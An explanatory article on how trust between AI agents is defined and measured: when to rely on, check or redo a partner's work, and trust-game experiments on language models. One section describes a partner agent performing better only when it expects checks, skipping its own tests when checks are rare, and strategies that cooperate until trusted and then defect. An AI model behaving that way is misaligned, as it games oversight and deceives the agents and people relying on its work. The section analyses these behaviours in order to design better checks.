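# Trust between AI agents: how it is measured from behaviour and when it is misplaced

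## What it means for one AI agent to trust another

Trust between AI agents is the willingness of one AI program to depend on another program's work when that work might be wrong. Suppose a coding agent maintains a payment service, and a second agent sends it a patch (a small set of code changes) to fix a rounding error. The first agent can merge the patch as it stands, which takes no extra work now but may break the service later. It can test the patch, which takes time and computing power but will probably catch most faults. Or it can discard the patch and write the fix itself, which avoids the risk of relying on its partner but also gives up its help. Research on trust between agents is largely about which option an agent picks, and how that choice changes as the partner's earlier work turns out well or badly.

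Both programs in the example are language-model agents: a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses the program's actions, calls its tools and writes its messages over many steps. Such agents increasingly divide tasks among themselves and review one another's output. Chu and Huang (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that an agent can err by accepting unreliable work, which passes errors on to whatever depends on that work, or by checking so exhaustively that it loses the savings it hoped to gain by delegating. Researchers call the agent that decides whether to depend on another the trustor, and the other agent the trustee or partner.

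### What an agent remembers

Unlike a human colleague, a language-model agent carries no memory of a partner from one run to the next unless the software around the model supplies it. The model produces each action from the text it is given, called its context, and is unchanged when the run ends. What an agent "remembers" of its partner is therefore text that a person or program has placed in the context, such as earlier messages, a log of test results, or a note that the last three patches worked.

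Experimenters supply this text in different ways. Chu and Huang start each scenario in a fresh context and, at every later turn, append all the instructions, actions and feedback so far. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, has agents play a series of games together and carries only a running summary from one game to the next. In a comparison condition, Chen leaves out the summary, so the same model plays the same partner with no record of their earlier games.

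An agent's trust in a partner therefore depends partly on stored records. If someone deletes the file of past results, the agent loses the trust that rested on it, even though the partner is as reliable as before. This lets experimenters wipe the history, run the same agent again and see what difference the history made, which they cannot do with people.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and cooperation

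People use trust, trustworthiness, reliance and cooperation interchangeably in everyday speech, but the experiments make little sense unless the four are distinguished. In most work on AI agents, trust is a trustor's willingness to bear the risk that a partner fails. The trustor shows it by making a choice that would leave it worse off if the partner did fail. Trustworthiness is how reliably the partner does what the trustor depends on it to do. Reliance is the act of using the partner's work or advice, for whatever reason. Cooperation is broader still and covers any acting together or for one another's benefit.

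An agent may rely on a partner it does not trust because it has no alternative. The philosophical paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives the example of a climber who takes a companion's hand, despite doubting the companion's grip, because there is nothing else to hold. Soldiers who surrender to an enemy they expect to shoot them are in the same position. The paper describes both as trusting behaviour without an attitude of trust. A coding agent is also in this position if it merges a patch it doubts because the service is down and it has no permission to run tests. An observer who counted the merge as a sign of trust would be mistaken.

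Cooperation without trust is more common than it sounds. An agent with spare computing time may review a partner's tests out of generosity, expecting nothing back and losing nothing if the partner wastes the help. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager will punish the colleague for harming the employee. He appears to trust the colleague, but the threat of punishment removes most of the risk, so he can cooperate without trust.

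A trustor may depend on a partner that is not trustworthy. For example, a coding agent might merge a partner's eleventh patch unread because the first ten worked, even though the eleventh changes a part of the system that the partner has never handled. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) separates two mistakes that would look the same from outside. The trustor may overrate the partner and so underestimate the danger, or it may rate the partner correctly and accept too much risk anyway. More information about the partner would help only with the first mistake. The paper also lists the problems caused by too little trust: the trustor passes over good partners, waits for more proof than it needs, checks so often that it interferes with the work, and specifies the task so tightly that the partner cannot use what it knows.

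Predictability is another concept close to trust, but Mayer and colleagues reject it as a substitute. A boss who always punishes people who bring him bad news is predictable, so nobody risks bringing him any. A partner agent whose patches always fail is predictable in the same way.

### Where the main definitions disagree

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the definition of trust that economists and computer scientists find easiest to work with. His 1988 essay "Can We Trust Trust?" defines trust as the trustor's subjective probability that another agent will do something helpful, or at least harmless. The trustor makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, and the action has to affect what the trustor does. We call someone trustworthy when the estimate is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. For the coding agent, trust would be its estimate of how likely the patch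 is to be sound. That estimate is high enough if it passes a threshold that depends on how much harm a bad merge would do and how much effort a test would take.

A program can also store and revise a probability. Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalizing Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), is the usual starting point for studying trust as a quantity that software computes, although his model also drew on social and psychological factors.

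Mayer and colleagues say their definition of trust parallels Gambetta's but adds vulnerability, which they consider critical. They define trust as a trustor's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because it expects that party to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control it. This makes trust a willingness to depend on a partner rather than an estimate of how it will act. Someone may judge a partner very likely to succeed and still be unwilling to depend on it. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish this willingness from the risky act itself, which depends on both the level of trust and the danger the trustor perceives. Two agents with the same trust in a partner can therefore act differently because one has more to lose.

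Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for finding a partner trustworthy. Ability is competence within a particular domain, so someone trusted to do technical analysis may not be trusted to phone an important client. Benevolence is the partner's wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. The three can vary separately. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company may damage a protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues also include a trait of the trustor, its propensity to trust, which determines how much it trusts a stranger before it has any evidence about them.

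Some of this carries over to software easily. Ability is whether the partner can write correct code in this language, and one might read integrity as whether it reports truthfully that it ran the tests. Benevolence is harder to apply. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, summarise earlier research on people's trust in AI as mainly about ability and reliability, since most researchers assumed that AI systems have no good or bad intentions. They think this assumption is becoming outdated. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to partners whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so anyone who applies it to a patch-writing program has either assumed that the trustor perceives the program that way or left out the condition without saying so.

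Castelfranchi and Falcone go furthest from Gambetta. They hold that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that only an agent with beliefs and goals can trust anyone at all. The coding agent must want something, here a working payment service. It must believe that the partner is competent, that the partner will in fact do the job, and that depending on the partner is necessary or at least better than not doing so. Where the partner has a mind of its own, the trustor also needs beliefs about its intentions, its persistence and its confidence in itself. From these they build a degree of trust between 0 and 1:

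degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief that the partner will do it

Each factor measures how strongly the trustor holds one belief. The last factor is itself the product of two beliefs, that the partner intends to act and that it will persist. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful in practice, because a partner that lacks the ability to do a task is also more likely to give up.

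The decomposition helps a trustor choose a remedy because it shows the source of the doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent is certain of its partner's skill and good intentions but sees only a 0.7 chance that the partner had a working copy of the system to develop on. The product is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if the agent is certain of the working copy and the partner's intentions but assigns 0.7 to the partner's skill. The remedy is to repair the environment in the first case and to find a better partner in the second, but the overall probability is the same in both. Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that some trustors would delegate in one case and refuse in the other, despite the equal odds. They also give the trustor a limit on the damage it will tolerate, which can rule out a choice however unlikely the damage is.

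Castelfranchi and Falcone are responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commercial dealings the word "trust" adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. They agree that he would be right to discard the word if trust were only subjective probability, but they argue that the probability must be based on something. An anxious father deciding whether a young man is safe company for his daughter asks about the young man's character and upbringing, not the colour of his car. A theory that starts with the probability cannot explain why character is relevant and the car's colour is not. This seems correct, but it is narrower than their title suggests, because a defender of Gambetta can accept all of it as an account of how people arrive at their estimates. An agent making a single choice about whether to merge may need only the overall probability. It also needs to know the basis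 for that probability when it has to decide what to find out next, or how far a good record in one kind of task carries over to another.

Philosophers have mostly asked how trusting a person differs from relying on a clock. The usual source for an answer is Annette Baier's 1986 paper "Trust and Antitrust", which is cited for the view that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that readers have simplified her view. Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", which leaves room for a response between disappointment and betrayal. An editor whose author misses a deadline has reason to feel let down. If the author finishes the article and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because the arrangement called for some loyalty. Baier's later lectures, in The Tanner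 Lectures on Human Values, also use "let-down" alongside "betrayal", as the less pompous word.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* replaces the simplified account with one that can be used without settling whether a program can feel betrayed. On this account, to trust someone is to make oneself reliant on them within a joint enterprise, by doing one's own part on the assumption that they are doing theirs. The attitude of trust is a disposition to behave this way over a range of situations. Other philosophers, including Paul Faulkner, treat the attitude as basic and explain the behaviour in terms of it. Starting from behaviour matters here because an experimenter can then apply the account to a machine.

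### Why experimenters define trust by behaviour

Most researchers on AI agents treat trust as a matter of behaviour. Yan and colleagues describe it as voluntary exposure to risk, based on beliefs about another agent. Chen borrows a method from experimental economics and infers trust from what an agent pays rather than what it says about itself. In Chen's game, an agent can spend a coin to check a teammate's answer, and a wrong answer that nobody checked can be fatal, so an agent that keeps its coin is betting that the teammate is right. *The Problem of Trust*, a philosophical paper that also separates trust from mere reliance, gives a similar example of trust, in which a car owner hears that the repairs will be extensive and does not ask for a second quote.

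Measuring trust from behaviour has practical advantages. Yan and colleagues note that people sometimes report distrusting an AI system but keep using its output. There is no reason to suppose that a language model's answers to a questionnaire are a better guide to its choices. A choice is harder to fake when the model has to give something up to make it. The experimenter can also give any model the same choice without first deciding whether language models have beliefs, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition would require. Chen says explicitly that the measure supports no claim about internal representations of belief, or about trust in its fuller human sense.

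A coding agent that merges a patch without testing it may trust its partner, but it may also merge everything out of habit or give no weight to the damage a bad patch would do. An observer can't tell which from a single merge. Chen therefore requires more of a measure than that the agent stand to lose something by its choice. The behaviour should also change with the partner's history, be specific to particular partners, and not simply reflect the trustor's own skill at the task. An agent that merges out of habit fails the first of these tests, because it merges as readily after three failures as after three successes. Chen's comparison of each model with a memoryless version of itself similarly removes the effect of the model's general level of caution, which is roughly what Mayer and colleagues call propensity.

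Indifference to risk is harder to exclude. An agent might follow its partner's record closely and still care too little, or too much, about what happens when the partner fails. Changing the record alone would not reveal this. A test would also have to vary the stakes, for example to see whether an agent that merges a change to a help page unread also merges a change to the payment code unread. Chen's game has one fixed set of payoffs, so it cannot separate an agent's trust in its partner from its attitude to risk. Chu and Huang observe that a reliable partner's work may still deserve a check when an error would be severe, and that a check on an unreliable partner is wasted if no result could change the decision. The number of checks is therefore weak evidence of trust unless one knows what resources a check takes, how much harm an error would do and what else the agent could have done.

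## Choosing to rely on a partner, check its work or do the task oneself

The coding agent with a patch in front of it can merge the patch, test it or write the fix itself. Four quantities settle which option is cheapest. Let p be the probability that the partner's work is right, L the loss from accepting wrong work, c the cost of a check, and s the cost of doing the task oneself. Suppose for now that a check always gives the correct verdict, and that an agent that finds an error then does the task itself. The expected costs are:

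- relying: (1 − p)L
- checking: c + (1 − p)s
- doing it oneself: s

An agent that relies on its partner loses nothing unless the partner is wrong. An agent that checks always spends effort on the check, and it must also redo the task if it finds an error. Checking therefore beats doing the task oneself when p, the probability that the partner is right, is above c/s, where c is the effort of checking and s is the effort of doing the task. Relying beats checking when p is above 1 − c/(L − s), where L is the harm from a wrong answer in the same units, provided L is greater than s.

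Take L = 10, c = 1 and s = 3, in any common unit. The agent should do the task itself when p is below 1/3, check when p is between 1/3 and 6/7 (about 0.857), and rely when p is higher than that. Three partners show the pattern:

| Chance the partner is right | Relying | Checking | Doing it oneself | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | Do it oneself |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Check |
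| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | Rely |

Medicine has used a similar rule for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is between them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a similar cost formula for a worker who can hand a task to an AI system. The formula includes the cost of redoing the task after finding an error and a cost for using the AI system at all. The cost of using the system is the same whether the worker relies on it or checks its work, so it favours doing the task oneself but does not affect the choice between relying and checking.

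### How the boundaries move

If the loss from a wrong answer rises from 10 to 100, the boundary between checking and relying moves from 0.857 to about 0.990. An agent should therefore rely on a partner that is right 90% of the time for the help page but check its work on the payment code, even though the agent's estimate of the partner is the same in both cases. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent's own stored records, using the example of a customer's address saved sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. Both shipments use the same record, so no score computed from that record alone could distinguish them.

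When checks take less effort, checking is best over a wider range of p. At c = 0.5 the agent should check whenever p is between about 0.17 and 0.93. At c = 2 the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.71. Above c = 2.1 checking is never best, and the agent should rely on the partner when p exceeds 0.7 and otherwise do the task itself. An agent that gains access to a fast test suite will therefore start checking partners it used to rely on, even if its estimate of p for each of them stays the same.

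Both boundaries also depend on the agent's own skill. If doing the task costs it 5 instead of 3, they fall to 0.2 and 0.8. The agent becomes more willing to involve a doubtful partner because doing the task itself costs more, and more willing to skip the check because fixing any error the check found would cost more too.

### What a check is worth

The expected value of information is how much seeing a check's result lowers the agent's expected later costs, not counting the check's own cost. With p = 0.6 and no check available, the agent's best option is to do the task itself at a cost of 3. If it could see the verdict for free, it would accept right work at no cost and redo wrong work at a cost of 3. Since the work is wrong 40% of the time, the expected cost would be 1.2. The information is therefore worth 1.8, so the agent should check if checking costs 1. With p = 0.9 the information is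 worth only 0.7, which is less than the cost of the check, so the agent should skip it.

The value of checking peaks at p = 0.7, where relying on the partner and doing the task oneself are equally good and the agent gains most from knowing which is right. The peak is 2.1, so a check that costs more than that is never worthwhile. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) likewise finds that the diagnostic value of an investigation is highest near the point where an agent would switch actions. The paper also rewards its agents for being first to make a discovery, which can justify an investigation that has no effect on their choice. Measuring such agents' doubt by how often they investigate would therefore overstate it.

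A check has no value if its result cannot change the agent's decision. This can happen because the error is too minor to be worth fixing. If accepting a wrong figure in an internal draft means a loss of 2 and redoing the calculation means a loss of 3, the agent would leave the error in even if it found it. It can also happen because the check is too weak. Suppose the partner's patches are right 95% of the time, and a quick test gives the correct result only 60% of the time, whether the patch is right or wrong. A failed test then raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 7%. With a loss of L = 10 for accepting a wrong patch, the expected loss from accepting it after a failed test is 0.73, compared with 3 for redoing the work. The agent would therefore merge the patch whether the test passed or failed.

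Wang and colleagues show that testing a patch does not make merging it safer if the agent will merge it whatever the result. A pass lowers the estimated risk and a failure raises it, but on average the estimate equals the risk the agent started with. They credit a 1966 paper by Howard with the principle that information has value only through the decisions it can change. Chu and Huang apply the same principle when they score models against an optimal policy in 324 scenarios.

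An agent that judges each check separately can skip checks that would be useful together. Suppose the partner is right 92% of the time and the agent has two independent tests, each correct 80% of the time. One failed test raises the chance of an error to about 26%, but accepting the work is still better than redoing it, so either test alone has no value. If both tests fail, the chance rises to about 58% and the agent should redo the work. Using both tests therefore has a value of about 0.25. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by having their program look two checks ahead whenever no single check appears worthwhile.

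The program sits between an agent's plan and its execution. In simulated tasks where some of the agent's stored information had gone out of date, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information, over 640 test cases each run three times. By the evaluation's count, neither let a harmful action through. The saving depended on the experimenters supplying the cost and reliability of every check, which few agents have in practice. The program was also cautious, allowing only 44% of proposed actions to go ahead, compared with 39% for the static policy.

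### When to stop checking

So far the agent has known p, but with a new partner it has to estimate p from experience. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or poor, meaning right 40% of the time. The chance that the partner's first piece of work is right averages 0.675. With the original costs (L = 10, c = 1, s = 3), the agent should check that work.

If the work passes, the agent applies Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how well it predicted the result. A good partner passes with probability 0.95 and a poor one with probability 0.40, so the chance that the partner is good becomes 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.70. The chance that its next piece of work is right is then:

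0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 0.79

This chance is below 0.857, so the agent should check again. After a second success it rises to about 0.87, and the agent should stop checking. Chen finds that language-model agents also check a reliably correct teammate far less than one with no history.

In this example, a failure changes the agent's estimate of its partner more than a success does, because a good partner rarely fails. If the first check finds an error, the agent then needs five successes in a row, instead of two, before it should stop checking. It never refuses the partner's help, because even a partner known to be poor is right more than a third of the time, and checking its work takes slightly less effort than doing everything oneself.

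An agent should stop checking after two successes only if the next job is the last. There is still a 15% chance that the partner is poor. A third check raises the expected cost of the current job from about 1.33 to 1.40, but it may expose a poor partner before the following job. Over the two jobs, relying on the partner both times has an expected cost of about 2.66, compared with about 2.47 for checking once more and using the result to decide what to do next. A fourth check is worthwhile only if at least about four more jobs will follow.

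These figures apply when only checks reveal errors in time for the agent to learn from them. An agent that stops checking also stops learning, so its estimate stays at 0.87 whatever the partner does next. If somebody then replaces the model behind the partner with a cheaper one that is right 40% of the time, relying on it loses an average of 6 per job, compared with 2.8 for checking. The agent's records don't reflect the change, so it goes on trusting the partner. An occasional check would reveal the problem, and so would a rule that gives successes less weight as they age.

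In other settings, an agent learns about a partner by relying on it. Chu and Huang give an example with three jobs, the first and last of the same kind. For each job, the agent can delegate for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that guarantees the result but hides how the partner would have done. Between the first and last jobs, a software change may alter the partner's ability at that kind of work. If the partner succeeds at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup fee of 3.50. If the partner fails, the expected cost of delegating is 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup.

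Delegating the first job brings the expected total to 6.63, against 7.54 for starting with the backup. Most of that difference comes from the first job itself, where delegating is better anyway, and about 0.23 comes from what the agent learns. An agent that takes over difficult work as a precaution therefore loses evidence about its partner as well as the partner's help. The middle job is of an unrelated kind, so its outcome should not affect the last decision.

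### Imperfect checks and uncertain costs

Real tests miss faults and reject good work. Suppose a check gives the correct verdict 90% of the time and everything else stays the same. The range in which checking is best shrinks from 0.33–0.86 to 0.50–0.80. At both ends of the old range, the agent now does better to skip the check, because a wrong verdict would sometimes lead it to accept a bad patch or rewrite a good one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same effect in medicine, where the test's accuracy determines how far apart the two thresholds are.

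An imperfect check also means that higher stakes favour checking only up to a point. Suppose a partner is right 80% of the time and the check is the same 90% one. If the harm from a wrong answer is below about 10, the agent should rely on the partner. Between about 10 and 61, it should check. Above 61, it should do the task itself without checking, because an answer that passes the check still has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, which is too great a risk at those stakes. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for a model in which the agent can decline to act instead of doing the task itself. If the check is imperfect, there is always some level of harm above which the agent should decline without checking.

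Checking can be more or less thorough, so the choice also includes how much to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* distinguishes light checking, which catches obvious errors, from deeper checking, which requires more work, such as recomputing the answer or consulting an expert. The check that takes the least effort may miss subtle errors.

An agent will rarely know L, the loss from a mistake, precisely. If it is unsure but its estimate is right on average, it can use that average in the formula, because expected loss rises in proportion to L. A biased estimate is more serious, and underestimating L can be much worse than overestimating it. If a partner is right 90% of the time, an agent that believes L is 50 when it is really 10 will check unnecessarily, which adds 0.3 to its expected loss. An agent that believes L is 10 when it is really 50 will rely on the partner, which adds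 3.7. This added loss, compared with the best available action, is called regret. When the stakes are unclear and checks use few resources, it is reasonable to err towards checking.

A small chance of a disaster can also have the same expected loss as a larger chance of a nuisance. Wang and colleagues use a softer version of Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit on tolerable damage. Their program rules out any action whose probability of serious harm exceeds a set level, even if acting would have a lower expected loss.

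### Partners that respond to checking

The formulas use the same p for work the agent checks and work it does not, but a partner that knows when it is being checked may be more accurate on checked work. Suppose it is right 95% of the time when it expects a check and 70% of the time when it does not. An agent that announces its checks will see only the 95% rate and estimate that relying on the partner carries an expected loss of 0.5 per job. Once it stops checking, the expected loss will be 3 per job. Unannounced checks avoid this problem because the partner cannot tell which work will be checked.

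People sometimes do less when someone controls their work. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes an experiment in which one participant could set a minimum level of performance for another, who then chose how much to do. Most of those under control did less than they would otherwise have done. When asked, most who reacted badly said that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. The controlling participant's payoff did not rise or fall steadily with control.

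The control in that experiment was a minimum requirement, not an inspection of finished work, so the result applies to checking only by analogy. It also gives no reason to think that a language model resents being tested. The cost model can represent a partner that works better or worse when checked, if it has separate probabilities for checked and unchecked work. If a partner is right 90% of the time when unchecked and 80% of the time when checked, checking costs 1.6 and relying costs 1.0. An experimenter would have to measure whether a particular language-model partner works better or worse after a message announcing a test.

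A partner with its own aims may wait for the checks to stop and then exploit the other agent's trust. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, although both do better if both cooperate. Their trusting strategy begins by checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the strategy checks only a quarter of the rounds, chosen at random, and cooperates without checking in the rest. If it catches a defection, it goes back to checking every round. A rival strategy exploits this by cooperating until it has won the other player's trust and then defecting.

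In a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing well, the trusting strategy was the most common when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3, compared with a payoff of 1 for a round of mutual cooperation. It had an advantage over always checking because it lost less of its payoff to checks. It did best with an intermediate rate of checking. When it checked too rarely, it lost ground to the late defectors if the payoff lost per check was moderate, and to players who always defected if the loss was very large. Late defectors also dominated short games with very high stakes, even against players who checked a quarter of the time, because one successful betrayal gained more than could be recovered in the remaining rounds. The model favours the trusting player by assuming that checks never give a wrong verdict, but disadvantages it by assuming that the late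 defector knows exactly when trust begins.

When a partner responds to the chance of being checked, checks can also deter it from cutting corners. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) notes that someone who delegates a task could save money by checking only some of the time, but that an agent expecting few checks may then break the agreement. Suppose a partner saves 1 by skipping its own tests, and loses future work worth 10 if a check exposes it. Random checks on more than a tenth of its jobs make skipping unprofitable, so the partner does its tests and the checks find nothing. An agent that valued checks only for the information it expected from them would then stop checking, which would give the partner a reason to skip its tests again.

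## Investment games, questionnaires and persuasion as measures of trust

An observer who does not know the stakes cannot tell how much trust an agent shows when it merges a change without reading it. Economists avoid this problem by setting the stakes themselves, in a game played for money. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) described the game that has become standard. It was called an investment game in that paper, and many later researchers call it the trust game.

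### How the trust game works

Two strangers, a trustor and a trustee, each receive $10. The trustor may send any part of its $10 to the trustee, and the experimenter triples that amount. The trustee then returns as much or as little as it likes, and the game ends. If the trustor sends $6, the trustee receives $18 on top of its own $10. If the trustee then returns $8, the trustor finishes with $12 and the trustee with $20, so both have gained. If it returns nothing, the trustor finishes with $4 and the trustee with $28.

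A trustee that cares only about money will return nothing, and a trustor that foresees this will send nothing. Yet in Berg and colleagues' original experiment, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and the average was $5.16. The players were anonymous and played only once, so nobody could have been protecting a reputation or fearing punishment. Trustees returned $4.66 on average, so trustors lost a little money on average. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later experiments found the same loss, which suggests that people don't send money purely as an investment.

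Let x be the amount sent and r the share of the tripled money that the trustee returns. The trustor finishes with:

10 − x + 3rx = 10 + (3r − 1)x

Sending money therefore pays when r is above 1/3. In the original experiment, trustees returned about 0.30 of what they received. A trustor that wants the most money on average should send all $10 if it expects r to be 0.4, and nothing if it expects 0.3. No expectation about the partner would lead such a trustor to send $5. People who send middling amounts must also be reluctant to gamble everything, want to share, or like to split things in half, so the amount sent is a poor guide to how reliable the trustor thinks its partner is.

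### Separating trust from generosity, risk and imitation

A trustor may send money because it wants the trustee to have it. The tripling makes generosity cheap, since a gift of $6 gives the other player $18. To separate generosity from trust, the economist James Cox had other people play the same game without the return stage in "How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity" (2004). Economists call this version a dictator game, and anything a player sends in it is a gift because nothing can come back. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average amount sent was $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. So about 60% of the money would have gone to the other player anyway, and only the remaining $2.4 depended on the chance of getting something back. Cox also ran a version in which trustees received money that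 no trustor had chosen to send. Anything they gave in that version was generosity, and anything extra that trustees returned in the ordinary game was a response to the trustor's choice.

The $2.4 still depends on the trustor's appetite for risk. An experimenter can control for this with a second game that keeps the gamble but removes the partner's decision. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) let a trustor choose between a sure $10 and trusting a partner, which pays $15 if the partner reciprocates and $8 if not. If the partner reciprocates with probability p, trusting earns an average of 8 + 7p dollars, which is more than $10 when p is above 2/7, or about 0.29. In the second game, a random draw with the same p replaces the partner's decision. A trustor that demands better odds from a person than from the draw is reacting to something other than risk, such as the prospect of betrayal.

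Unlike Cox's human subjects, language models have probably been trained on many accounts of this game, with its $10 endowment, its tripling of the money sent and its average transfer of about half. A model may answer "$5" because that is how such accounts usually continue, without considering its partner. An experimenter can test for this by changing the rules so that sending half becomes a bad choice. If the experimenter multiplies the money by 1.2 instead of 3, the trustee has to return five-sixths of what it receives before the trustor breaks even. An agent that still sends half is probably imitating what people did in the original game.

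### Language models as trustors

Xie and colleagues ran the first large set of these games on language models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. The models played 53 invented characters, each with a name, age, job and background, and wrote their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding how much to send. GPT-4's characters sent an average of $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game, where the recipient could not return any money. So only $0.6, or about 9% of the amount sent in the trust game, depended on the possibility of a return, compared with 40% for the people in Cox's experiment.

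Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, because the difference between the amounts it sent in the two games was statistically significant (p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test). But the difference was a quarter as large as it was for people, which fits better with GPT-4 mostly being generous with imaginary money. A smaller model, Llama2-13b, did not send more in the trust game than in the other game.

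GPT-4 did better when the odds were explicit. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, its characters trusted more often as the stated probability p rose, much as people did. In another pair of games, the model could take a fixed sum or accept a 46% chance of winning more. When the chance depended on another player's choice, 72% of GPT-4's characters accepted it, but only 21% did when it was a plain gamble with the same odds. The figures for people were 54% and 29%. GPT-4's choices therefore depended heavily on whether the prompt mentioned a person. Most of the models also sent more to a partner labelled as human than to one labelled as a language-model agent, so results about human partners may not apply to teams of agents.

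It is also unclear whether these games measure the trust of the model or of the character it plays. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a similar design and points out that the trustor moves first, so its decision depends only on its assigned character. A cautious accountant and a warm-hearted teacher may send different amounts because the model has learned how such people talk. Xie and colleagues used the written reasoning to rule out random choices, but *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that a model's stated reasoning does not reliably show what produced its decision. Xie and colleagues can still argue against randomness without the reasoning, because GPT-4's choices changed in an orderly way with the odds.

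Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used better controls on a newer model. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks, but in one the users mostly wanted to help others and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The copies then played the trust game, a version of it in which a random device set the amount returned, and the dictator game.

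The copy trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person when shown a record of ten exchanges in which that person had returned little, and $7.19 to a device with the same record. A general dislike of risk would have reduced both amounts, so it does not explain the difference. The copy trained on helpful users also gave more to a user of AI assistants in the dictator game, so generosity explains part of its larger transfers.

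Kumar and colleagues separately asked each copy how much it expected back if it sent the full $10. When the partner was a user of AI assistants with a record of ten generous exchanges, both copies expected about $15, but one sent about $8.6 and the other $3.7. A trustor interested only in money would send the full $10 on that forecast, so something besides the forecast reduced the amount the second copy sent. The training documents described people's use of AI assistants, not how to play investment games, yet they changed what the models sent. This makes it harder to treat the amount sent as a judgement of a particular partner, since it also reflects how the training data described people in general.

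The results only partly held for a second open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The copy trained on exploitative users again sent more to the device than to a person with the same poor record ($3.5 against $1.5). However, the copy trained on helpful users sent the device $6.5, so in this model it was more generous than the other copy to machines as well as to people.

### Eliciting what a model expects from trustees

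Yan and colleagues measured the expectation without asking a model to send anything. They wanted each model's prior, which is the range of returns it considers likely before it sees any evidence about a trustee. Their method, iterated in-context learning, resembles passing a story along a line of people until little remains except what the tellers were inclined to say. It works as follows:

1. The experimenters choose a starting share, such as 0.9, and simulate five trustees. The trustors invest $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, the experimenters triple each sum, and each simulated trustee returns each dollar it receives with probability 0.9.
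2. They show the model the five results and ask what fraction the next trustee will return.
3. They use the model's answer as the new probability, simulate five more trustees, and show the model only these new results in a fresh prompt.
4. They repeat the process for 30 rounds.

The starting share fades because each answer mixes the evidence with the model's prior. Yan and colleagues represent the prior as a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, with two parameters α and β. The five trustees receive $75 between them, so a model that reasons by Bayes' rule would on average predict:

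(α + total returned) / (α + β + 75)

For example, a hypothetical prior with α = 10 and β = 15 has an average of 0.4. If the trustees return 0.9 of the $75, the model's first prediction is 0.775. The next is about 0.68, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining gap from 0.4. After ten rounds about 6% of the original gap is left, so chains that began at 0.9 average about 0.43 and those that began at 0.1 average about 0.38.

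Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yan and colleagues applied this method to 20 models. For each model, they ran 30 chains from each of nine starting shares from 0.1 to 0.9, or 270 chains in total. The predictions usually settled within 20 rounds. They compared these predictions with human trustees' returns from a meta-analysis, which average 0.372 with a standard deviation of 0.114. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130 (zero means the distributions are identical). GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people give. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two separate peaks, as if they described two kinds of trustee.

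Small differences in these averages can determine whether a trustor gains or loses money, because the human figure is only just above the break-even share of 1/3. A trustor gains about 12 cents per dollar sent at a share of 0.372 but loses 4 cents at 0.32, where a trustor that wanted only to make money would send nothing.

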